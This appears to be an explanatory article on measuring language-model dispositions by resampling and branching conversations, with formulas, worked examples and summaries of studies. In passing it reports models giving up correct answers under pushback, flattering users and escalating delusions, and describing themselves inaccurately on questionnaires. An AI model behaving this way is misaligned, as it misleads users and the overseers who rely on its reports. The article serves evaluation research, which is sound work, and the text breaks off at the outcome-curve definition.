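# Estimating what a language model tends to say by resampling and branching conversations

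## Why a single conversation says little about a model

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT uses one to continue a conversation between a user and an assistant. Researchers often want to know how a model tends to behave, such as how often it flatters, refuses, gives dangerous advice or sends a distressed person to a doctor. A single conversation is weak evidence of these tendencies, because the same model can produce an enormous number of different conversations from the same opening message. Researchers therefore repeat and branch conversations. They generate a reply again from the same point, follow several continuations, change an earlier message or the user, and count how often each behaviour occurs. They want to estimate the model's disposition, which is how its chance of a given behaviour depends on the conversation, over a stated set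 of conversations.

### Where chance enters

A model writes a reply one token at a time. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the process in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program called the decoder draws one token at random according to them. That token is added to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish with negligible probability, but many sensible ones remain.

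A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T=1$ the decoder uses the model's probabilities as they stand. Lower values favour the leading tokens, and at $T=0$, by convention, the decoder always takes the token with the highest score.

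At each turn, the chat software sends the model the whole transcript so far, including the model's own earlier replies, and the next reply depends on all of it. A phrase that appeared by chance in the first reply therefore becomes part of the input for every later reply, just as the user's messages do.

### The probability of a whole conversation

One complete conversation, with all user and assistant turns in order, is a trajectory. For a conversation of $n$ exchanges, write it as $\tau = (u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_n, a_n)$, where $u_t$ is the user's message in exchange $t$ and $a_t$ is the model's reply. Its probability is

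$$P(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} q(u_t \mid c_{t-1}) \; p(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $c_{t-1}$ is the conversation up to the end of the previous exchange; before the first message, $c_0$ contains only the operator's standing instructions, if there are any. The history $h_t$ is everything in the conversation before the reply in question, so it consists of $c_{t-1}$ followed by $u_t$. The term $q(u_t \mid c_{t-1})$ is the probability that this user writes this message at this point, and $p(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model, at its current settings, answers with this reply. The second term is itself a product. If the reply consists of tokens $o_{t,1}, o_{t,2}, \ldots, o_{t,L}$, then

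$$p(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} p(o_{t,k} \mid h_t, o_{t,1}, \ldots, o_{t,k-1})$$

The chance that a whole conversation follows a model's usual course is the product of the chances at each reply, so it falls quickly as the conversation gets longer. If a model has a 90% chance of taking its usual course at each of ten replies, only about 35% of conversations will follow that course from start to finish.

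The formula also shows three ways two conversations can diverge. First, the decoder can sample a different reply $a_t$ from the same $h_t$. Second, earlier draws can make $h_t$ itself different. Third, the user's message, which enters through $q$, can differ, because another person (or the same person on another day) would have typed something else. A single transcript combines all three effects, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

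### What temperature 0 leaves in place

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the variation between replies, but it doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs at the higher temperature the public may use. It leaves only one possible reply to a given history, the one built from top-scoring tokens, so a behaviour that occurs in 30% of ordinary replies to some message will appear either always or never.

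A single conversation shows how a model responds to one user's wording, and different wording can change its answers even with sampling switched off. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0. They posed multiple-choice mathematics questions and then sent the same short follow-up nine times, adding no new information. When the follow-up was "You are wrong", the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano fell from 31.5% to 19.1% at its lowest point, and that of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 41.0% to 29.1%. "Are you sure?" lowered each model's accuracy by about five points. When the researchers repeated the question to Gemini instead, its accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points. These are small, old models, and GPT-4o held up better, so the sizes of the drops may not carry over to newer systems.

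Temperature 0 does not always switch sampling off completely either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services give varying answers even at this setting. The answers vary because computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. In an example from *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process customers' requests in batches, and the order of the sums changes with the batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting differences in the last digits are enough to change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different replies, all of which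 matched for the first 102 tokens.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these rounding effects are negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore has the most effect where the model could easily have chosen a different token anyway.

Engineers who run a model on their own machines can make its output repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows the model by about 34% on average. They can do this even at a higher temperature if they also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws. Anyone can then reproduce the transcript exactly, but it is still one trajectory, and reproducing it adds no information about the others the model could have produced.

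### The same task in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated runs differ in practice. The team took about 600 tasks from existing tests, including writing code, querying databases, school mathematics and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long a boy called Jay needs to reach 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the piecemeal version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. Another language model played the user. The team ran 15 models ten times on each task in each format, at temperature 1, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000.

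Scores fell by an average of 39% when models received the task in pieces over several turns. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations by crediting the best answer a model gave at any turn.

The team ran each task ten times, so they could test whether the models had become less able or more erratic. An average cannot separate the two, because a model that always solves six tasks out of ten scores 60%, and so does one that solves nine of them two times in three. Laban and colleagues therefore defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a task's ten scores, roughly what a good run achieves, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving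 about 50 points between a good and a bad run of the same task. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the good-run score fell from 83 to 71 and the bad-run score from 70 to 20, so someone who watched only one conversation might have seen either a good run or a bad one.

The split between aptitude and unreliability deserves some caution because answers on four of the six tasks are either right or wrong. With ten runs, the 90th percentile, which is the measure of aptitude, stays at 100 as long as two runs succeed. A model whose success rate on a task fell from ten in ten to three in ten would therefore show lower reliability but no loss of aptitude. The wide variation between runs is well supported, but the claim that ability stayed nearly intact is less certain.

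Part of the scatter seems to come from the models' own early replies. On the code and mathematics tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suspect that a premature answer contains guesses about details the user has not yet given, and that the model then builds on those guesses. Because this compares different conversations, some of the gap may reflect differences between the tasks. Still, the correct programs that models eventually reached in piecemeal conversations were 27% longer than those from single messages, which leftover guesses would explain.

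A supplementary experiment varied the temperature of the tested model and of the simulated user separately, which comes close to isolating the sources of variation.

| Unreliability, in points | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One message, model at temperature 1 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| One message, model at 0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| In pieces, model and user both at 1 | 49.8 | 41.0 |
| In pieces, model at 0, user at 1 | 51.0 | 31.8 |
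| In pieces, model and user both at 0 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

With a single message, setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between runs. In the piecemeal conversations, it did not reduce the variation for GPT-4o-mini until the user's temperature was lowered too, and even then a spread of about 30 points remained for both models. Laban and colleagues attribute the remainder to tiny early differences that grow with each turn. Rounding can create such a difference by deciding a near-tie between tokens in the first reply.

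*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the models misunderstand what the user intends and have lost no capability. The weakness is also at least partly fixable. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li et al. (2026) raised performance on the piecemeal tasks from 62.6% to 75.1% by training a model to hold back when it lacks information. The models in the original study are dated, which Kamath, Artzi et al. (2026) acknowledged in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* when they gave it one of the conference's two top awards, but they judged that its conclusions still held. Laban's team has since retested models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks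 and that the average fall shrank from 39% to 33%, though the average could improve without the runs agreeing any better.

### Similar totals, different courses

Conduct is harder to count than right and wrong answers, and the order of events within a conversation also matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to users who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. The study tried fourteen opening messages on two models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the chat window and the API (the connection programmers use), for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns. A language model played a trusting, suggestible user, and two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, including flattery, escalation and referral to outside help.

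In the chat window, the two models referred users to help at nearly the same average level, 0.81 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.85 for ChatGPT-5, on a measure that weights each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). But ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, whereas ChatGPT-5's started low and increased towards the end. For a user whose beliefs grow more extreme as the conversation goes on, this difference in timing could matter more than the total. Each average comes from fourteen conversations and has a standard error of around 0.3, so the models' true levels could be further apart. The graders did agree more about referrals than about any other behaviour.

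Those curves are also averages, and single conversations changed more abruptly. One grader described a ChatGPT-4o conversation in which the model calmed the user and recommended professional help for the first five turns, but "suddenly after around turn 7 it switched" and escalated rapidly. In another, the model did not suggest rest and a crisis line until around turn 15. ChatGPT-5's escalation score averaged only 0.28, but its standard deviation across conversations was 0.44, so a few conversations went much worse than the average suggests. Kirgis and colleagues ran each opening only once per model and interface. The spread in their scores therefore combines differences between openings with chance, and it cannot show whether a conversation that went badly would do so again.

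The same study shows that $p$ can change with the interface and the date, though the trajectory formula treats it as fixed. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat window. ChatGPT-5, reached through the same API connection, showed roughly ten times more negative than positive behaviour in an August 2025 benchmark, but by October the balance had reversed. A description of the model should therefore include the interface and the date as well as the model's name.

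### One opening, two verdicts

Suppose a user plans to leave a salaried job and put all their savings into a café, and asks a model about the plan. In one run, the reply happens to begin with congratulations. Encouraged, the user describes the menu, and by the fifth exchange the model is drafting a resignation letter. In a second run, the reply to the same message happens to begin by asking how many months the savings would last. The user calculates four, and by the fifth exchange the model is recommending that they keep the job for now. Someone who saw only the first run might report that the model flatters people into reckless decisions, while someone who saw only the second might report that it gives sober financial advice, and both could support their reports with accurate quotations.

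Now suppose the model opens with the congratulations 60% of the time and with the question 40% of the time. Suppose also that it ends up endorsing the resignation in 80% of conversations that open with the congratulations and 10% of those that open with the question. Its overall chance of endorsing the resignation is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The first observer would have estimated this chance at 1, and the second at 0.

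## Deciding which statistic will represent the disposition

The 52% in the café example is an average over everything that could follow one opening message. It doesn't show that 92% of the endorsements came from conversations that opened with congratulations. A researcher could report the average, the difference the congratulations made, or another summary of the same tendency. The researcher has to choose before generating any conversations, because each summary needs a different kind of sample. One reply from each of many histories is enough to estimate an average, but not to estimate how the chance of the behaviour varies between histories, and adding more histories does not help.

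### Five summaries of a tendency

Let $X=1$ if a reply shows the behaviour and $X=0$ if it doesn't. The grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides which. For a history $h$, the chance that the next reply shows the behaviour is

$$r(h) = P(X=1 \mid h)$$

Researchers estimate $r(h)$ by generating several branches, which are continuations of the same history, and taking the share that show the behaviour. This share, the per-history rate, approaches $r(h)$ as the number of branches grows.

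The most familiar summary is the average rate. It requires a stated population $D$ of histories, in which each history has a weight $D(h)$ and the weights add up to 1:

$$\mu = \sum_h D(h)\, r(h)$$

The weights given to different conversation histories might come from a set of invented test conversations or from real traffic, and they can affect the average as much as the model does. If a model misbehaves only when users mention a lawsuit, its average rate of misbehavior depends on what share of the histories mention one.

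The distribution of per-history rates keeps the information that averaging discards. For any $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$F(x) = P_{h \sim D}\big(r(h) \le x\big)$$

is the share of histories in which the chance of the behaviour is $x$ or less. The between-history variance, $\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r(h))$, condenses the spread into one number.

A researcher who suspects a particular cause can measure the response to a feature of the history. Write $h^+$ for a history that contains the feature, such as a user's remark that they are a doctor, and $h^-$ for the same history without it. The average response is

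$$R = E\big[r(h^+) - r(h^-)\big]$$

Persistence concerns successive replies in one conversation. If $X_t$ records whether reply $t$ shows the behaviour, then

$$K = P(X_{t+1}=1 \mid X_t=1) - P(X_{t+1}=1 \mid X_t=0)$$

When $K=0$, the previous reply carries no information about the next. When $K=1$, a conversation that has started one way never changes.

Finally, the worst case is the highest chance of the behaviour in any history from a permitted set $H$:

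$$M = \max_{h \in H} r(h)$$

It takes no account of how common that history is, which suits behaviours so harmful that even a rare opening for them matters.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A shows a behaviour in 10% of its replies to every history, while model B shows it in every reply to 10% of histories and never in the rest. Both have an average rate of 10%.

A researcher draws 1,000 histories at random and takes one reply from each. Both models produce about 100 positive replies, and the count varies around 100 by the same amount for both, because each reply is an independent draw with a 10% chance of being positive. Even with a million histories, the researcher couldn't distinguish the models by their counts, and would have to work out from the text what B's positive histories had in common.

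A second branch from each history separates the models at once. When the first branch is positive, the second is also positive 10% of the time for A and 100% of the time for B. If $X$ and $X'$ are two branches from the same randomly drawn history,

$$P(X'=1 \mid X=1) = \frac{E[r(h)^2]}{E[r(h)]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

For A, $\sigma^2$ is 0 and the formula gives 0.1. For B, $\sigma^2$ is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the formula gives 0.1 + 0.09/0.1 = 1. With 100 histories and two branches from each, the researcher should expect about 18 mixed pairs (one positive and one negative) from A and none from B. Two branches per history are enough to estimate the variance, but estimating the finer shape of the distribution takes more. In general, $k$ branches per history let the researcher estimate the averages of $r$, $r^2$ and so on up to $r^k$, but not the averages of higher powers.

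The difference matters to users because someone who gets a bad reply from A can regenerate it and will get a good one nine times in ten, whereas B will repeat the fault every time. Also, if the conversation histories that cause B's bad replies make up a tenth of the test set but a thousandth of real conversations, B's average falls from 10% in the test to 0.1% in real use, while A's stays at 10%.

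| Statistic | Model A | Model B | What to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 10% | 10% | Many histories, one reply each |
| Distribution of per-history rates | Every history at 10% | A tenth at 100%, the rest at 0% | Two or more branches per history |
| Response to a feature | 0 for any feature | Up to 100 points, if the feature marks the right histories | Histories with and without the feature |
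| Persistence | 0 | High if whatever triggers the behaviour stays in the conversation | Successive replies in one conversation |
| Worst case | 10% | 100% | A search for bad histories, then fresh branches from them |

Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case. Thirty random histories would include at least one of B's troublesome ones 96% of the time, but if only one history in 10,000 were troublesome, a sample of 1,000 would include none 90% of the time. The highest rate in a sample can also overstate the true maximum. If a researcher took ten branches from each of 1,000 histories with model A, one or two histories would probably show the behaviour in at least five branches, even though the true rate is 10% for every history. The researcher could catch this error by sampling new branches from those histories.

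Some real models look more like B than A. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 2,262 everyday dilemmas. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cut-price trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Each dilemma had two possible actions, one of which expressed a trait such as impulsiveness or empathy. The team sampled 20 replies per dilemma from each model at temperature 1, and asked ten people which action they preferred.

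In dilemmas where the people split about evenly, an average of more than 91% of a model's 20 replies still recommended the same action. A fair coin tossed 20 times lands on its more common side about 59% of the time on average. So a model that recommends the impulsive action in half of all dilemmas reliably recommends it in some and caution in others, rather than choosing at random in each. The instructions probably strengthened this pattern by telling the models to recommend only one action. Each dilemma was also a single message, so the result may not apply to long conversations.

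### Whether a behaviour persists

Researchers often describe persistence with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. Here the states are "behaviour present" and "behaviour absent". In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) applied such a chain to refusals, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, which they defined to include any wrong answer. They asked three small open models a series of questions on related topics and counted how often one state followed another. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset.

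The team reported the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, $P(1 \mid 1) + P(0 \mid 0)$, which equals $1+K$. The table lists $K$. The last column comes from a follow-up with Llama 3.1, one of the models, in which Simhi and colleagues compared replies to the same question after different preceding replies.

| Behaviour and dataset | Rate after a reply that showed it | Rate after one that didn't | $K$ | $K$, same question (Llama only) |
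|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Sycophancy, user gives right answer | 55% | 23% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user gives wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Refusal seems by far the most persistent behaviour only when the question varies. When the question is held fixed, $K$ falls from 0.59 to 0.05 on one refusal dataset and from 0.57 to 0.17 on the other. The comparison is loose, because the last column covers a single model and a selected set of questions. But a fall is to be expected, because the team had put similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one request for a dangerous recipe will probably refuse the next, whether or not it has just refused.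 Model B would also seem persistent if its trigger were a topic and the user stayed on that topic. Every positive reply would then follow another one, even if the earlier reply had no influence.

Simhi and colleagues also found that persistence largely disappeared when they shuffled the questions into a random order. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent context, but shuffling also separates similar questions, so it can't show which explanation is right. The fixed-question results are better evidence that earlier replies have some influence, and they suggest that it is modest for most of these behaviours. The team found similar values of $K$ for sycophancy and hallucination, from about zero to 0.40, in two larger commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but did not repeat the fixed-question test on them.

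Persistence and average rate are separate quantities. Hallucination on Natural Questions and sycophancy towards a mistaken user have nearly the same $K$, but the first chain settles at a rate of about 70% and the second at about 13%. He and colleagues, whose repeated "You are wrong" messages lowered models' accuracy, calculated this settling point for right and wrong answers. If $p_{TF}$ is the chance that a right answer turns wrong at the next turn, and $p_{FT}$ the chance that a wrong answer turns right, the long-run accuracy is

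$$a_\infty = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF} + p_{FT}}$$

If a model abandoned 10% of its right answers and corrected 5% of its wrong ones at each turn, its accuracy would drift towards 0.05/0.15, or 33%, wherever it started. In the same notation, $K = 1 - p_{TF} - p_{FT} = 0.85$, so the drift would be slow.

The chain tracked the observed accuracies fairly well over ten turns. When the follow-up was "Think again", its errors at the last turn were 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The long-run figure depends more heavily on the assumption that the transition rates stay constant. Under repeated "Are you sure?" messages, Gemini's calculated long-run accuracy was 25.8%, but the lowest value observed in ten turns was 36.4%. Simhi and colleagues also found some influence from replies two and three turns back, which a chain with one step of memory leaves out.

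### Averages, distributions and situations

Psychologists have long disagreed about what a personality trait is, and researchers who study language models have borrowed several of their definitions. The simplest defines a trait as an average tendency. *How Stable, Really?* describes work by Fleeson and Gallagher, who had people repeatedly rate their behaviour over the past half hour. People's general descriptions of themselves predicted their overall levels of behaviour, yet the typical person varied more from moment to moment than people differed from one another. According to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people account for only 18 to 33% of the variance in how people express the five main personality traits from moment to moment.

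If a disposition is an average, models A and B have the same disposition. This definition works for forecasting how many bad replies a million similar conversations will contain, but not for finding what causes those replies.

Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, proposed that a trait is the whole distribution of a person's momentary states, together with the mental processes that produce them. An outgoing person has many sociable moments and some quiet ones, and both the typical level and the spread belong to the trait. Whether this definition distinguishes A from B depends on what counts as a state. If a state is a single reply, both models have the same distribution, 10% positive and 90% negative. The distributions differ only if a state is the chance $r(h)$ in a given history. Anyone with access to a language model can estimate that chance by sampling many replies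 to the same history, whereas psychologists can't rerun a moment of someone's life.

Latent state-trait theory separates the situation from chance explicitly. Heo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models*, set out its definitions for a measurement $Y$ of a person $P$ in a situation $S$. The state is $\tau = E(Y \mid P, S)$, the score we should expect from this person in this situation. The trait is $\xi = E(Y \mid P)$, the score we should expect from the person in general. The effect of the situation is $\zeta = \tau - \xi$, and the error is $\epsilon = Y - \tau$, so that

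$$Y = \xi + \zeta + \epsilon$$

For a language model, the person becomes the model and the situation becomes the history. The state is then $r(h)$ and the trait is $\mu$. Both A and B have a trait of 0.1. For A, the situation has no effect, and the error is 0.9 when the behaviour appears and −0.1 when it doesn't. For B, the situation contributes 0.9 in a tenth of histories and −0.1 in the others, and the error is always zero. The variance splits in the same way:

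$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}\big(r(h)\big) + E\big[r(h)(1-r(h))\big]$$

The total is 0.09 for both models, but it comes entirely from chance in A and entirely from the history in B. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, use this kind of decomposition to judge language models that play simulated people. They describe behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise.

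The theory also explains why one reply per history is not enough. As Heo and colleagues point out, a single measurement on each occasion can't separate the effect of the situation from error. In their simulations, a model with one score per occasion underestimated reliability by about half when situations had large effects. With two scores per occasion, the bias stayed below 1%. In psychology the second score is usually another question on the same questionnaire. For a language model it can come from a second branch, which separates the situation's effect from error more cleanly because it repeats exactly the same situation.

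### A position on a scale

Knowing that B misbehaves in a tenth of histories doesn't tell us which new histories will make it misbehave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict this by giving each model a position $\theta$ on a scale, such as risk aversion, and each test question a range of positions that lead to the right answer. The idea is adapted from the mathematics of exams. In a standard exam model, the chance of a correct answer keeps rising with ability. Propensities (the paper's word for tendencies of this kind) differ because either too little or too much can lead to a wrong answer.

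One of their questions offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest average value, $15. A reckless model picks the $500 gamble, and an overcautious one picks the $10. The range for this question runs from $b_l=-3$ (very risk-seeking) to $b_u=1$ (slightly cautious).

The formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower limit and the other falling at the upper limit. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ (a function here, not a standard deviation), it is

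$$P(\text{success} \mid \theta) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'w)^2}$$

Here $w=(b_u-b_l)/2$ is half the width of the range, and $a'=a+e^{1/w}-1$ controls how steep the sides are, where $a$ is the basic slope. The denominator makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the range. Adjusting the slope keeps the chance near one half at the limits, even when the range is narrow.

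For the lottery question, $w=2$, and a basic slope of 1 gives $a'=e^{0.5}\approx1.65$. A model at the midpoint, $\theta=-1$, always succeeds. The chance of success is 0.90 at $\theta=0$, 0.54 at the upper limit of 1, and 0.17 at 2. To estimate $\theta$, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran each model on about 250 questions with different ranges and chose the value that made the observed successes and failures most likely. For models given no instruction about risk, they estimated −1.34 for GPT-4o, −2.79 for Llama 3.2 and 1.10 for a small Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The formula would give these models success rates of about 99%, 63% and 49% on the lottery question.

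No single $\theta$ can describe Model A if its success rate is the same on every question, because the formula predicts near-certain success on questions whose ranges centre on $\theta$ and failure on those whose ranges lie far away. Model B fits well if its troublesome histories all lie on one side of a limit and the curve is steep. If a stray word triggers the behaviour instead, B fits no better than A. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need two numbers instead of one. Adding a spread to the position could distinguish a model that is moderately cautious every time from one that swings between extremes.

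The scale slightly improved predictions of results on new tests. The team used ratings of 18 abilities that each question demands to train a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, and then added ratings for propensities. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guesswork. Across 12 models, the added ratings improved this score by 0.019 on public tests that the classifier had not seen. When all the tests contributed to the training data, the gain was 0.0015, which chance could explain. These comparisons check whether the ratings of the questions are useful, and only less directly whether one number can describe a model.

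*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach from four propensities to 28, including need for power, agreeableness and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each for an intended range, and GPT-5.1 then judged the ranges without seeing the intended ones. The two ranges matched exactly for only 30.5% of questions. Both limits were within one level for 83.2%, but one level is not a small error on a seven-level scale. Every intended range also extends to one end of the scale, so a single question can detect too much or too little of a propensity, but not both. The release contains no measurements of any AI system, so it is not yet known how well the 28 positions predict behaviour.

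### Whether the tendency belongs to the model

Someone might object that behaviour which depends this heavily on the history isn't the model's own. The behaviour disappears if B's troublesome histories are removed, so perhaps the measurement describes the histories. Psychologists had the same argument about people. Walter Mischel observed in 1968 that correlations between personality traits and behaviour rarely exceeded 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variance (Jayawickreme, Fleeson and colleagues, 2021, in *Personality Dynamics*). Many researchers concluded that situations mattered and personality hardly did.

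Mischel's later work with Yuichi Shoda suggests a better answer, which is to describe personality through "if-then" patterns. One person may be anxious before exams but calm at parties, while another is the reverse. Their average anxiety may be identical, but their patterns differ. Similarly, A and B respond differently to the same histories, so the difference must come from the models. A response that depends on the history is still a disposition, just as sugar is still soluble when it is dry.

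The answer works only if B's rule holds for new histories of the same kind, and doesn't just describe past failures. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave language models identical personality instructions in four settings. The assigned personalities came through clearly in small talk and a joint decision task, but less clearly in a negotiation and when comforting someone. Han and colleagues suggest that the models were adapting to the situation as humans do, rather than being inconsistent. One way to check is to repeat each setting with new conversations and see whether the same differences return.

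To find out what is distinctive about a model, researchers also need to give several models the same histories. Tinhof and Mayer (2025) explain why in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, a guide to the psychological method. When each person meets different, unrecorded situations, researchers can't separate the effect a situation has on everyone from one person's particular response to it. They can if they fix the situations in advance. This matters for language models because their patterns overlap, and a shared pattern is a disposition of each model but doesn't distinguish them. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models from different families, average agreement never fell below 83%, even on dilemmas that divided people.

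### Why not ask the model?

Giving the model a personality questionnaire would take much less computation. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether questionnaire answers match the advice models give. They turned questionnaire statements into dilemmas and compared each model's agreement with the statements to its advice in the matching dilemmas. To exclude dilemmas with an obvious right answer, they used only those where fewer than 70% of people agreed on what to do. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

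That contrast is striking but not decisive, because a rating on a seven-point scale and a share of dilemmas are different units, and the share depends on how tempting the impulsive options are. The rankings are stronger evidence against the questionnaires, because the models that described themselves as more impulsive often did not give more impulsive advice.

A questionnaire is itself an unusual conversation history. The chance of a given reply when the model is asked to rate a statement may differ from the chance when a user has five minutes to book a flight. Taubenfeld and colleagues note that models' answers are also sensitive to a question's wording and format. Even a truthful answer would have to compress a varied pattern into one number. *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* gives the example of a person who is reserved at work and sociable with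 family, but must choose a single rating for "sociable". Model B would face the same difficulty if asked how often it misbehaves, because "10% of the time" would be accurate but would describe model A equally well.

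## Branching a conversation and resampling from each turn

To get many replies to the same history, a researcher needs only the transcript. Anyone who has the text can cut it at any point, send it to the model again and collect a new continuation. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a conversation to its planned length and save the history $h_t$ at each turn, including the user's message that awaits a reply.
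2. Pick a turn $t$ and send $h_t$ to the model $m$ times, to get $m$ independent replies.
3. Add a user message to each branch, get the model's answer, and carry on until the branch is as long as the original conversation.
4. Grade each ending as 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Calculate the share of the $m$ endings graded 1.
6. Repeat from other turns.

The share in step 5 estimates the chance that the conversation ends in the behaviour, given everything up to that point. If the researcher instead stops each branch after one reply and grades that reply, the same procedure estimates the per-history rate $r(h_t)$.

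The replies in step 2 are independent only if the model generates a new one for each branch. Some test software stores replies and reuses them when a request is repeated, so ten branches would all get the same reply. Meridian Labs, which develops an auditing tool called Petri, prevents this by giving sibling branches with identical input separate entries in the store.

Step 3 also requires user messages. A fixed script can stop making sense if the model's reply changes. In the café example, a scripted description of the menu would not answer a question about savings. A simulated user can respond to each branch, but its random choices add to the spread between endings.

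### Full trees, single branch points and fresh conversations

Branching again at every turn of every branch produces a tree. With three branches at each of six turns, the tree contains 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 assistant turns and 729 endings. Running 729 separate conversations would take 729 × 6 = 4,374 assistant turns. The tree needs fewer turns because its endings share their early turns, but this sharing also makes the endings less informative, since all 729 descend from just three first replies.

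In the café example, all three first replies would be congratulations, or all three would ask about savings, in 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of trees. In those trees, the 729 endings would give an estimate of about 80% or 10%, respectively, for how often the model endorses the resignation. The true figure is 52%.

| Design, with six turns per conversation | Assistant turns | Endings | Distinct first replies |
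|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, three branches at each turn | 1,092 | 729 | 3 |
| Separate conversations, same number of endings | 4,374 | 729 | Up to 729 |
| Separate conversations, same cost as the tree | 1,092 | 182 | Up to 182 |
| One conversation, then 50 branches from each of its turns | 1,056 | 301 | Up to 51 |

In the last design, each branch continues without dividing again. This takes about as much compute as the tree and shows how the chance of the behaviour changed along one conversation, using 50 endings to estimate each point. Only the 50 branches from the first turn can be used to estimate the overall rate, because all the others share at least one of that conversation's replies.

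Branching at a single turn takes even less compute. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write user messages that provoke failures. They generated several versions of one user message and followed each with a single continuation, to keep the number of samples from growing exponentially.

### The outcome curve

Let $Y=1$ if the finished conversation shows the behaviour, and let $c_t$ be the conversation up to the end of exchange $t$. The outcome curve is the chance of the final behaviour given the conversation so far:

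$$g_t = P(Y=1 \mid c_t)$$

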